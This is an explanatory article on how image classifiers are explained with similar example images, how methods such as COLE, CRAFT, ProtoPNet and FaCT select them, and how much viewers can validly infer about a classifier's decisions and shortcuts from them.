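# Explaining image classifiers with similar example images, and how people judge the AI from them

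## What the similar images show and what a person has to judge

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as a bird species, or "dangerous" and "not dangerous". Most classifiers today are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers, using labelled example pictures (the training data), until most of the labels come out right. These networks often work well, but nobody can tell from the numbers why a particular picture got its label. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to supply such reasons. Some of its methods show images, usually from the training data, that the network processes in much the same way as the picture in question.

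In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed participants a photograph of a person near railway tracks (the classified image) that an AI had labelled "dangerous" (the predicted class). The screen also showed five other photographs that supposedly activate the AI in a similar way (the concept images). Müller and Klausing simulated this AI, so the example illustrates the form of the explanation but is not evidence about any real railway system. Some real methods show snippets cut from other pictures, while others show the whole training images closest to the classified image, called its nearest-neighbour images.

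### What it means for two images to be close

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes them through a stack of layers, and each unit in a layer combines numbers from the layer before into one new number, its activation. The bird classifiers in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) take in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. In one of these networks, a common design called ResNet-50, a layer near the end produces 2,048 activations for each of 49 positions in the image. Averaging over the positions gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, which is how the network represents the image. The last layer uses only this list to compute a score for every species, and the highest score gives the predicted class.

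Two images are close for the model when their lists of activations are close. Suppose a network had only three units at this point, and the railway photograph produced the activations 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. A photograph with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7 would be a good candidate for a concept image, but one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 would not. The numbers don't show whether the first unit responds to a person close to a rail or to gravel.

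The model and a person can therefore disagree about which pictures are similar. Training rewards a network for getting the labels right, so any property that helps with this can affect the list of similar images, whether or not people would group pictures by it. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared how people and a network judge similarity. They used a standard classifier's activations for about 24,000 pictures of objects to work out which of three pictures the network would treat as the odd one out. They then looked for the properties behind those choices and behind millions of human choices. People mostly grouped the objects by what they are, while the network gave far more weight to how they look, such as whether they are round, green or stringy.

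The resulting neighbours can be strange. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) examined a standard classifier that placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Given three pictures from broadly different categories, this classifier picked the same odd one out as most people in 36% of cases, while blind guessing would give 33%. People agreed with one another in 62%. How a network is trained matters a good deal, since a model that had learned from images without labels reached 57%.

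Synthetic images show an extreme form of this mismatch. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated pictures that produce activations at a chosen layer matching those of a real photograph. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the pictures generated for late layers resembled noise, and people did little better than chance at naming the object. Concept images are real photographs, so they won't look like noise, but an odd-looking one is still ambiguous. The method may have picked badly, or the network may really group these pictures together by something a person would overlook.

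### What other explanations offer instead

The most common explanation for an image classifier is a saliency map, a heatmap of the areas in the image that contributed to the decision. In the railway case, it might colour the person and the nearest rail. Müller (2024), in *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, points out that such maps show which areas contributed but not how the model used the information there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate this with a network that estimates age from faces. For three different people, the heatmap falls on the eyes but doesn't show which features of the eyes the network used. Example images for the units involved suggest that it used large irises for the small child, the visible white of the eye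 for the young adult and wrinkles for the person over 60.

Concept-based explanations try to fill this gap by conveying what the model detected in the image. One way to do this is to show similar images or snippets, which can also be combined with heatmaps. In an earlier railway experiment, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) put a heatmap of the areas the AI had supposedly used beside five snippets of what it had supposedly detected there.

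Other concept-based explanations use words and scores. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe one such method, TCAV, in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. A person first collects pictures that contain a concept, say "close to the tracks", and pictures that do not. A simple program then finds the direction in the space of activations that best separates the two groups. The TCAV score is the share of a class's training images for which a tiny step in that direction raises the class's score. The concept counts as related to the class if the TCAV score clearly differs from the scores of randomly assembled "concepts". Concept bottleneck models build named concepts into the network, which first predicts a score for each concept and then computes the class from these scores alone. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) mentions such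 models with about 50 concepts per class on average and describes them as hardly explainable.

When an explanation uses named concepts, someone has to choose in advance which concepts to test. TCAV, for example, cannot show that gravel matters if nobody thought of testing gravel. Concept images don't have this restriction, but they come without names, so the person looking at them has to work out what the five photographs have in common.

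Researchers can also use feature visualisation, which synthesises a picture by changing its pixels step by step to increase the activation of a particular unit or group of units. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note in *VITAL* that the usual methods often produce repetitive patterns and artefacts that people struggle to recognise, and propose a way to make the pictures look more natural. Even a clear picture shows what a unit responds to in general. As Achtibat and colleagues point out, it does not show which of the network's many concepts were involved in processing a particular photograph.

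### Three questions about the same screen

Someone who sees the railway photograph, its label and the five concept images can ask three questions. The first is whether the decision is correct, which depends on whether the person in the photograph is in danger. The second is whether the concept images fit the photograph by showing the same sort of situation. The third is whether the images suggest that the model used features that will work on new photographs, taken at other places and in other weather.

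The last question takes the most inference. If all the concept images share a feature with the classified image, it is called a retained feature, and its repetition suggests that the model relies on it. Varied features differ among the concept images, which suggests that the model does not depend on them. If the person's distance from the tracks is the same in all five images while the scenery changes, that looks reassuring. If the scenery is the same in all five, it may be a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that the model uses because it coincided with the right answer in training. A model can also use an irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant ones, which Müller and Klausing attribute to overfitting, meaning that training has tied the model too closely to the details of its examples. In either case, the model may fail when the scenery changes.

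Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image of a person crouching half a metre from the rails as "dangerous". If all five concept images show people just as close to the rails, on the same stretch of track with the same signal box behind them, they fit the classified image very well. But they also give a reason to worry about new images, because a classifier that has linked danger to this signal box could miss a person crouching beside the track in the next town. If the five images instead show people half a metre from the rails at five different stations, some standing and some walking, the fit is looser and the decision is still correct, but there is more reason to expect the classifier to work on images from the next town too.

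A classifier can also use a sensible feature and still give the wrong answer. A person half a metre from the rails but behind a solid fence is reasonably safe, so "dangerous" is wrong, even if the concept images point to distance from the tracks, which will often give the right answer in other cases.

Experiments do not always separate these questions. Müller and Klausing had participants press a button for "correct" or "incorrect" before any concept images appeared, and then rate how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. The button press records only the judgement about the decision, while the rating can combine all three judgements. In the earlier experiment, Müller told participants that the correctness of the decision, the match of the concepts with the image and their match with the decision were different aspects, and let them choose how to weigh these. A low score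 could therefore reflect any of these aspects, or the answer to an easier question that nobody asked, such as whether the features shown matter for danger at all.

### Counting acceptances and rejections separately

It is easier to measure whether people judge the decision itself correctly, if somebody knows the right answer. Researchers can then show people a mixture of right and wrong decisions, ask them to accept or reject each one, and count how often they judge correctly. A dataset supplies the right answer for bird species. The right answer is harder to establish for danger, because even train drivers disagree about which scenes are dangerous. Müller sorted the trials by whether the participant agreed with the AI.

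People's judgments of right and wrong AI decisions have to be scored separately. Suppose the AI makes 50 right and 50 wrong decisions. A person who accepts all of them judges 100% of the right decisions correctly and 0% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. A person who rejects all of them scores 0% and 100%, which is also 50% overall. The total is the same for blind trust and blind distrust, although they would have very different consequences in a safety system.

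Overreliance is accepting a wrong decision from the AI, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the overall accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. They argue that overall accuracy does not show whether people could tell good advice from bad. If the system is accurate enough, a user can score well by accepting all of its advice.

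Nguyen and colleagues sampled 300 right and 300 wrong decisions of a bird classifier and showed 30 of them to each of 33 lay people. Participants saw a photograph, the predicted species and example images of that species, and had to say whether the label was right. They accepted 90.99% of the right decisions but rejected only 22.28% of the wrong ones. They showed some ability to tell the two apart, but still accepted about 78% of the wrong decisions, just 13 points less than the right ones.

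The table compares these participants with three invented people. Its last column assumes each keeps the same habits when 88.59% of the classifier's decisions are right, which was its accuracy on the full test set.

| Person | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | Overall, about half the decisions right | Overall, 88.59% of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 89% |
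| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 11% |
| Gets four in five right of either kind | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Participants of Nguyen and colleagues | 90.99% | 22.28% | 54.55% | 83% |

On the realistic mixture, the person who accepts every decision scores highest without looking at a single image. An overall score therefore means little unless we know what share of the AI's decisions in the test were right. In an experiment in *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted a classifier's answers, and the classifier was right on 14 of every 20 images. A participant who assumed it was always right would score 70%.

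Separate counts for correct and incorrect advice don't show why a person accepted a correct decision. The explanation may have convinced them, or they may already have had the same answer in mind. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the two answers differed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates acceptance from these cases, separately for correct and incorrect advice.

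The accept-or-reject measure also doesn't capture doubts about how the model reached its answer. Someone who rejects "dangerous" because the same signal box appears in all five concept images may have found a real flaw in the classifier. But if the person in the photograph was in danger, the rejection still counts as underreliance.

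## How the similar images are selected

Müller and Klausing simulated their AI, so they could choose which five railway photographs to show. A real classifier needs a rule for picking a few images out of thousands or millions. These rules differ in which of the network's numbers they compare. Two rules can return such different concept images for the same decision that viewers would form opposite ideas of what the classifier relied on.

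### The nearest training images

The simplest method is to show the training images whose activations are closest to those of the classified image. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* describes this for ResNet-50, a network that represents each image as a list of 2,048 numbers. The program runs every training image through the network and stores the resulting lists. This takes a few minutes for a bird dataset with 5,900 images and up to an hour and a half for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. For each new image, the program computes its list, measures the distance to every stored list and sorts the training images by that distance.

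The measure here is the cosine distance:

D(Q, G) = 1 − (f(Q) · f(G)) / (‖f(Q)‖ ‖f(G)‖)

Q is the classified image, G is a training image, and f gives an image's list of activations. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The double bars mean a list's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the proportions within a list matter, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a distance of zero. In the earlier three-unit example, the good candidate for a concept image has a cosine distance of 0.006 from the railway photograph, and the poor one has a distance of 0.70. Other methods use the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, which also depends on the size of the numbers.

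This system also uses the nearest images to classify the input. The predicted class is the most frequent label among the 20 nearest images. Usually, though, the network's last layer predicts the class before the search for similar images begins, so the nearest images may not belong to the predicted class.

A list averaged over the whole image also mixes the bird with the branch it sits on. *Visual correspondence-based explanations* therefore adds a second step, which takes the 50 nearest images, divides each into a grid of 49 patches and sorts them again by how well their patches match those of the classified image. One version counts only the five best-matching pairs of patches, such as head with head, which are few enough for a person to check. Accuracy was about the same with five pairs as with all possible pairs (74.9% and 74.6% on ImageNet, 85.0% and 85.4% on birds). Re-sorting is much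 slower than the plain search. It took about 37 minutes for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, while a fast version of the plain search took 17 seconds.

### Weighting activations by their contribution

The list of activations contains everything the network has detected at that layer, whether or not it affected the decision. To score a class, the last layer multiplies each activation by a weight for that class and adds up the products, so each product is one unit's contribution to the score. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, proposed searching for neighbours with similar contributions and called the method COLE. They call this a twin system because the network makes the prediction and a separate search on the same dataset finds the examples. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes an earlier weighted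 search from the mid-2000s, in which Nugent and Cunningham approximated a network's behaviour around a single case with a linear formula and used its coefficients as weights.

COLE-HP is the version for networks in which the list of activations feeds directly into the class scores. HP stands for Hadamard product, which means multiplying two lists number by number. The program multiplies the classified image's activations by the weights of its predicted class, does the same for the training images, and measures the distances between the products. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) describes taking the candidates from the predicted class and showing the viewer the three nearest.

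A network with two units shows what difference the weighting makes. Suppose the first unit responds to a person close to a rail and the second to gravel. The weights for "dangerous" are 3 and 0.1, and the activations for the classified photograph are 2 and 4. Candidate A shows a person just as close to the rail but very little gravel. Candidate B shows a lot of gravel and a person much further from the rail. The network labels all three images "dangerous", so the same weights apply to each.

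| Image | Activations | Euclidean distance, raw | Contributions | Euclidean distance, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified image | (2, 4) | | (6, 0.4) | |
| Candidate A | (2, 0.5) | 3.5 | (6, 0.05) | 0.35 |
| Candidate B | (0.5, 4) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.4) | 4.5 |

A search on raw activations returns B. The viewer sees two pictures full of gravel and will probably suspect that the AI has learned to associate gravel with danger. This is wrong, because gravel contributes only 0.4 of the 6.4 points in the score. A search on contributions returns A, and the viewer concludes that the person's distance from the rail was decisive, which is correct for this network. If the large weight had been on gravel after training, the search on contributions would have returned pictures of gravel, and the suspicion would have been correct. Using cosine distance on the raw activations doesn't help, because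 B is still much closer (0.06) than A (0.35).

The weighted search can also mislead, because it only considers the score of the predicted class. If gravel also had a weight of −2 for "not dangerous", it would take 8 points off the competing score and contribute more to the decision than the person does, but it would still hardly affect which neighbours COLE-HP selects.

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) argues for weighting on the grounds that it finds neighbours that share both the predicted class and the features that were important for it. There is good evidence that the neighbours share the class. Across five tests that Kenny and Keane ran on small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, the nearest training image belonged to the network's predicted class 85% of the time with raw activations and 99.6% with contributions. The difference was tiny for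 handwritten digits and largest for a big network trained on other pictures, with 70% for raw activations and 98% for contributions.

These numbers are weaker evidence about the shared features. Kenny and Keane had removed the training images that the network misclassified, and COLE weights each training image by the class the network predicts for it, so the list already contains information about this class. High agreement is therefore expected even if the neighbours don't show a person what the network based its decision on.

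If more layers lie between the list and the scores, simple multiplication no longer gives the contributions, so Kenny and Keane estimated them with techniques developed for saliency maps. DEEL, which publishes explanation software, offers an implementation of COLE that supports a wider range of networks and estimation techniques.

### Splitting the activations into concepts

A nearest-neighbour search produces one set of images for the whole decision, and the viewer has to guess which shared features mattered. CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) produces a separate set for each concept. It grew out of an older method, ACE, which cuts images into segments, groups the segments with similar activations and tests each group with TCAV. Because the segments are irregular and the network needs a rectangular input, ACE fills the area around each one with a plain colour and rescales it. According to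 *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), this adds noise that distorts the model's predictions. CRAFT uses square crops instead, which need rescaling but no filling.

CRAFT cuts images from one class into crops, passes each crop through the network, and writes the activations into a table A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product approximates A. Each row of W is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. No number in U or W may be negative, so the method has to describe each crop as a sum of concepts.

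Suppose one concept has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and appears mainly in crops with rails, while another has the pattern (0, 3, 1) and appears mainly in crops with gravel. A crop with the activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the rail concept and one of the gravel concept. To illustrate a concept, CRAFT shows the crops that contain the most of it.

Next, the method measures how much each concept matters for the class. It varies the amounts of the concepts at random, computes the class score each time, and calculates the share of the score's variance due to each concept, called its Sobol index. For example, if the score is five times the amount of rail, plus the amount of gravel, and both amounts vary independently and equally, rail accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or about 96%.

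In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that the network never uses CRAFT's concepts to compute its score. CRAFT constructs them afterwards and estimates their importance. It also looks for concepts within one class at a time, so it may describe wheels separately for buses and cars without showing that the network represents both the same way.

HU-MCD, the method of Grobrügge and colleagues, is meant to make such concepts easier to recognise and to measure their importance exactly. It uses the Segment Anything Model, a program that finds the outlines of objects and parts, to cut up 400 images per class. It passes each segment's outline through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the area outside the outline, so it doesn't have to fill that area with a colour. It then groups the segments by their activations and defines each group's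 concept by the main directions in which those activations vary. It can split the activations of any image into one part per concept and a remainder, and their contributions add up exactly to the class score. The sum is exact even when the concepts explain less than half of the score, for example when they contribute 4 points out of 10 and the remainder contributes 6.

To test whether people understand these concepts, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 participants an image with one highlighted region and five sets of example segments from the same class. Participants had to choose the set the region belonged to. They were right in 70% of cases with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, which HU-MCD builds on. This is a large improvement, but the study covered only very different classes, such as zebras and container ships, and did not include CRAFT. Participants could recognise what the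 segments had in common, which is necessary for judging a decision from them, but the study did not ask them to judge any decisions. A set of segments can also point to a possible shortcut. For example, one concept for the class "tailed frog" consisted of human hands.

### Choosing images by their relevance to a decision

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues used in the age-estimation example, treats single units or groups of units as concepts. It works backwards from the class score. In the two-unit network above, the first unit contributes 6 points to the score of 6.4 and the second contributes 0.4. These points are the units' relevance, and the method distributes them among the units in the previous layer. If the first unit received three quarters of its input from one earlier unit and one quarter from another, those units get 4.5 and 1.5 points. Repeating this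 down to the pixels produces an ordinary saliency map.

The method adds a filter that blocks all paths except those through the units of interest (Schmid, Finzel and Kaidashova, 2025, *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*). This gives a relevance score and a heatmap for one concept at a time.

Achtibat and colleagues also select a unit's example images by relevance, whereas a common method is to show the images that activate the unit most. A high activation doesn't mean that the unit affected the score. For example, a photograph of a quarry might activate the gravel unit more than any other picture while gravel contributes nothing to the label "quarry". Ranking by relevance selects images in which gravel did affect the score. The reasoning is the same as for COLE-HP, but applied to one concept instead of the entire list.

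Explaining a decision through concepts can require too many example images. Schmid and colleagues applied concept relevance propagation to a network that distinguishes teapots from vases, and treated each of the 512 units in one layer as a concept. They compared each image with the most similar one from the other class and listed the concepts that only one of them contained. Even when they considered only the most relevant concepts, which together made up a quarter of the total relevance, a typical list had 17 entries. With five example images for each concept, a viewer would have to look at 85 images to understand one decision. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues point out that a network need not learn a separate, understandable concept for each unit, so some of these sets of five images may have no common theme.

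### Networks with built-in examples

All the methods so far add an explanation to a classifier that has already been trained. ProtoPNet, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2019, instead classifies images by comparing them with examples. During training, it learns prototypes, each a list of activations for a small part of an image. Training also ties each prototype to a patch of a real training image so that the prototype can be displayed.

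To classify a new image, the network compares each prototype with all positions in the image and keeps the best match. For each class, it then multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up. It outputs a label and pairs of image parts, such as the wing of the classified bird next to the wing of a training bird. Since the similarities produce the score, the network doesn't need to search for examples afterwards. Its measure of similarity may still differ from a person's, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite several studies that cast doubt on the faithfulness of such explanations.

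Developers also have to train a new network to use ProtoPNet, so it can't explain a classifier that is already in use. Kenny and Keane wrote in 2019 that such networks were less accurate than standard ones, but this is no longer always true. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) report that a successor called ST-ProtoPNet classified 88.0% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 78.7% for the standard ResNet-50. For dog breeds, the standard network was more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 83.3%.

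FaCT, the network of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, also computes its scores from concepts, but these can be of any size and can belong to several classes. At a chosen layer, it rewrites the activations at each image position as a sum of at most 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the version, from a dictionary of 8,192 or 16,384. All later layers work from this sum. The network uses a special type of layer whose output, for any given image, is a weighted sum of its input. The class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the same network without the dictionary.

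An exact sum can still be hard to take in. In one example, the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus", so many other concepts must have been involved. People also have to infer what each concept means from the images that activate it most. In one study, 38 volunteers saw ten such images per concept and rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than single units of a comparable network. The ratings show that people felt they could make sense of the images, but unlike the matching task of Grobrügge and colleagues, they didn't test whether people were right.

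Sharing concepts between classes helps explain the network's mistakes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball picture that FaCT had labelled "volleyball". Concepts for balls, jerseys and bare limbs had contributed to the scores for both sports. The images for the jersey concept came from both sports, so a viewer can see why the network mislabelled the picture.

### Generated images in place of training images

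Sometimes only the organisation that trained a classifier is allowed to see the training images, for example because they are medical scans. ProDG, by Borycki and colleagues, therefore generates its concept images with FLUX, a text-to-image model.

ProDG first recombines the network's units into new channels, each of which should respond to a single visual concept. It reverses this step in the last layer, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. To generate pictures for each channel with FLUX, it starts with a class name as the prompt and adjusts the prompt's numerical representation to increase purity. Purity is the channel's highest activation in the picture divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of all channels' activations at that position. If the vector is (0, 3, 4), its length is 5, so the third channel's purity is 4/5, or 0.8. Additional terms keep the prompt close to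 its starting point and the pictures different from one another.

To explain a decision, ProDG multiplies each channel's average activation by its weight for the predicted class and selects the channels with the largest products. It then generates pictures for these channels and marks the area where each one is active.

In a user study, participants saw an image with two sets of generated pictures and chose the set that fitted it better. One set came from classes that strongly activated the relevant channels, and the other from random classes. Participants chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that use real images. They did worse on birds, which look much more alike.

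Generated images can mislead people looking for shortcuts the classifier has learned. If a signal box appears in five training images, the classifier could have learned it from them, but five generated images may all include one because FLUX tends to put signal boxes next to railway tracks. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's biases affect the result and that it may fail to produce concepts missing from its training data. They suggest using specialised generators for specialised fields.

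### Choices that affect what a viewer can infer

With all of these methods, the explanation's designers still have to make some decisions, such as whether to show whole images or snippets. A viewer who sees whole images can notice if the scenery is always the same, but cannot tell whether it affected the classification. Snippets narrow down which parts of the image mattered, but they remove the surroundings. If the five railway photographs were cropped to the person and the nearest rail, nobody could tell that they all came from the same stretch of track.

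Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, combine the two. Their program collects the 50 nearest training images and identifies the most important parts of the classified image. For each part, it finds the most similar part in the 50 images, considering only parts that were important to the network's prediction for those images. In one of their examples, a network labelled a zebra "fence". Without the marked parts, a viewer would have seen only a zebra next to pictures of fences. The marked parts that matched were blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had linked fences to their typical surroundings.

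Designers also choose how many images to show. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) used three nearest neighbours for each handwritten digit, Müller and Klausing used five concept images, and the studies of HU-MCD and FaCT used ten per concept. The more images share a feature, the better the evidence that the classifier uses it. Suppose half of all the training images labelled "dangerous" contain a signal box that the classifier ignores. If the selection were random in this respect, the box would appear in all three images 1 time in 8, in all five 1 time in 32, and in all ten about 1 time in 1,000. Seeing it in all ten is therefore much better evidence than seeing it in all three. But real selections aren't random. Photographs from the same camera resemble each other in many ways, so images selected for another shared feature may also share a signal box. Showing more images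 also means including less similar ones, so the set as a whole resembles the classified image less.

A method that can separate concepts can show the viewer similar images for one concept or for several. A single set of images is quick to inspect but may leave out the concept that decided the classification. Several sets show more of the computation, but the viewer then has to weigh them against each other, ideally using each concept's contribution to the score.

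The last choice is whether the images may come from any class or only from the predicted one. An unrestricted search can show that a case is close, for example when 11 of the 20 nearest images are labelled "sparrow" and 9 "finch". A search within the predicted class would return only sparrows. Kenny and Keane give an example in which a network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0, and the three neighbours were all zeros that looked rather like a 6. The search used a version of COLE for networks with further layers, and it worked as intended by finding training images that make the mistake understandable. But a viewer who can't read the digits can't distinguish such images from ones that support a correct answer. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) deliberately created this situation by showing English speakers digits in the Indian Kannada script, again with three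 neighbours each.

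## What a set of similar images can and cannot prove

Concept images are a small sample from a large dataset. The viewer can see what they share with the classified image but has to infer why. If all five contain the same kind of signal box as the railway photograph, the classifier may depend on signal boxes, or it may ignore them and the match is a coincidence. Which is more likely depends largely on how many photographs in the dataset contain a signal box, and the viewer can't tell that from the five images.

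### How much a repeated feature tells the viewer

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. Here it is the probability that all five concept images contain a signal box if the classifier uses signal boxes, divided by the same probability if it ignores them. If a classifier that uses signal boxes always retrieves images with one, the first probability is 1. If the classifier ignores them, each concept image contains one with probability p, the share of images in the dataset with a signal box. The probability that all five contain one is then p⁵, and the likelihood ratio is 1/p⁵.

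Multiplying the viewer's initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The last column of the table is based on an example viewer who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the classifier uses the feature, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Share of the dataset with the feature | Chance of five out of five if the classifier ignores it | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion rises from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00032 | 3,125 | 99.7% |
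| 50% | 0.031 | 32 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.59 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 10% |

So the same five pictures can be nearly conclusive or worthless. The bottom row is realistic, because all the photographs that Müller and Klausing used come from a single railway testing facility. If a real classifier had learned only from these, every concept image would show the facility, whether or not the classifier depended on it. Somebody would have to test the classifier on photographs from elsewhere to find out.

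Real searches also return imperfect matches, because a network combines many features and the closest available image may lack one of them. Suppose a classifier that uses signal boxes retrieves images containing one 80% of the time, compared with 20% of images in the dataset. Each retrieved image with a signal box then multiplies the odds that the classifier uses them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each image without one divides those odds by 4. Five matches multiply the odds by 1,024, while three matches and two misses still multiply them by 4.

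How common a feature is in the dataset affects whether it should count as varied. Müller and Klausing treated a feature as varied if two or three of the five similar images matched the classified image. If half the dataset has the feature, three matches give a ratio of about 0.66, which is weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. But if only a fifth of the dataset has it, three matches are more than chance would usually produce, which is evidence that the classifier uses it.

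Viewers also don't decide in advance which feature to check, and a railway photograph has many, such as weather, gravel, fences and the colour of a jacket. Suppose there are 20 features that don't affect the classifier, independent of each other and each present in half the dataset. The chance that at least one appears in all five concept images is then 47%. If each is present in a fifth of the dataset, the chance is below 1%. So a repeated feature that the viewer noticed only by browsing deserves attention if it is rare in the dataset, but not if it is common.

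Some repetitions are hard to notice. Müller and Klausing mention concept images that all come from rural areas, or that all show sunny weather, without any scene appearing twice. Sunny weather is also common in photographs generally, so a viewer who noticed it could still conclude little from it.

### Features that occur together

The calculation assumes that, if the classifier ignores the background, the five backgrounds are independent random draws from the dataset. Photographs from the same camera break this assumption. If the five images are frames taken seconds apart, they count as a single draw. A background found in 20% of the data then has about a 0.2 chance of appearing in all five, and the likelihood ratio drops from 3,125 to 5.

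Irrelevant features can also accompany relevant ones. Suppose a stretch of track appears in 20% of all photographs, but in 90% of those with a person close to the rails. A classifier that uses only the person's distance from the rails will retrieve images of people close to them, and all five images will show that stretch of track 59% of the time. The ratio is again 1.7. The viewer needs to know how common the track is among images with the features the classifier uses, but doesn't know which features those are. The track's share within the predicted class is usually a better estimate than its share in the whole dataset, but someone with access to the data has to supply it.

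### Overfitting and shortcuts

An overfitted classifier uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones, while a classifier with a shortcut uses them instead. In the simplest case, the two produce different concept images for a person close to the rails:

| Person's distance in the five images | Background in the five images | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Always close | Varies | The classifier uses distance and ignores the background |
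| Always close | Always the same | Overfitting: it uses both |
| Varies | Always the same | A shortcut: it uses the background instead of distance |
| Varies | Varies | It uses something else, or the search works badly |

Both faults can make a classifier miss people in danger in other places, but a classifier that has learned only the background will also label harmless scenes "dangerous" if they show the familiar place. Müller and Klausing cite classifiers that fail to recognise cows on a beach and others that detect sheep where there is only green grass. Most participants in their experiment rated the AI about the same whether or not the background repeated.

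The second row of the table is ambiguous, though. If all the dangerous photographs in the dataset come from one location, a classifier that relies purely on a shortcut can only retrieve people who are close to the rails at that location, which looks exactly like overfitting. Distinguishing the two requires photographs in which location and danger don't coincide, such as a person standing far from the rails at the same location.

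Similar activations also don't prove that the network used the shared feature. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) found that networks that rely heavily on backgrounds often still learn the relevant features. The last layer gives the background too much weight, and retraining this layer alone can fix much of the problem. A search on raw activations could therefore return five images of people close to the rails even if the classifier bases its decision on the scenery. Searches that weight activations by their contribution to the decision, such as COLE, are less prone to this error.

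When a shortcut works every time in training, some of the relevant information may never reach the network's last layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested the same repair, retraining the last layer, on data in which an irrelevant feature coincided perfectly with the class. Accuracy rose from 49% to 68%, still well below the baseline network's 88%.

The opposite error is possible too, because a feature that varies among the concept images may still matter to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was easy to compute, and the other took a complicated combination of inputs. The network answered both perfectly on new data, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations just before the output, and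 the hard one for about 5%.

In a nearest-neighbour search, an image that differs from the query only in the hard feature can therefore be about ten times closer, in squared distance, than one that differs only in the easy feature. The search will mostly return images that match in the easy feature but vary in the hard one. A viewer would conclude that the network ignores the hard feature, even though one of its two answers depends entirely on it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in the kinds of network that classify images. In the railway case, the colour of the scenery is probably easier to compute than a person's distance from a rail, so a search on raw activations may exaggerate the role of the scenery.

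### When the images are evidence that the decision is correct

The concept images can also help a viewer decide whether the classifier's label is right. If the images come with their own labels and these match the classifier's, they seem to support its decision, but whether they do depends on which images were searched.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) took the three nearest training images from the predicted class only. If the classifier labelled a bird "lorikeet", participants saw three lorikeets, even if the bird was another kind of parrot. All three labels match the prediction with probability 1 whether the decision is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the labels give no evidence about whether the classifier is right. Viewers can still compare the birds' beaks and feathers, but that evidence comes from their own eyes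 and knowledge of birds.

With an unrestricted search, agreement does count as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a classifier's decisions are right. All five neighbours carry the predicted label for 90% of the right decisions and for 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 decisions:

| Labels of the five neighbours | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match the decision | 720 | 80 | 90% |
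| At least one differs | 80 | 120 | 40% |
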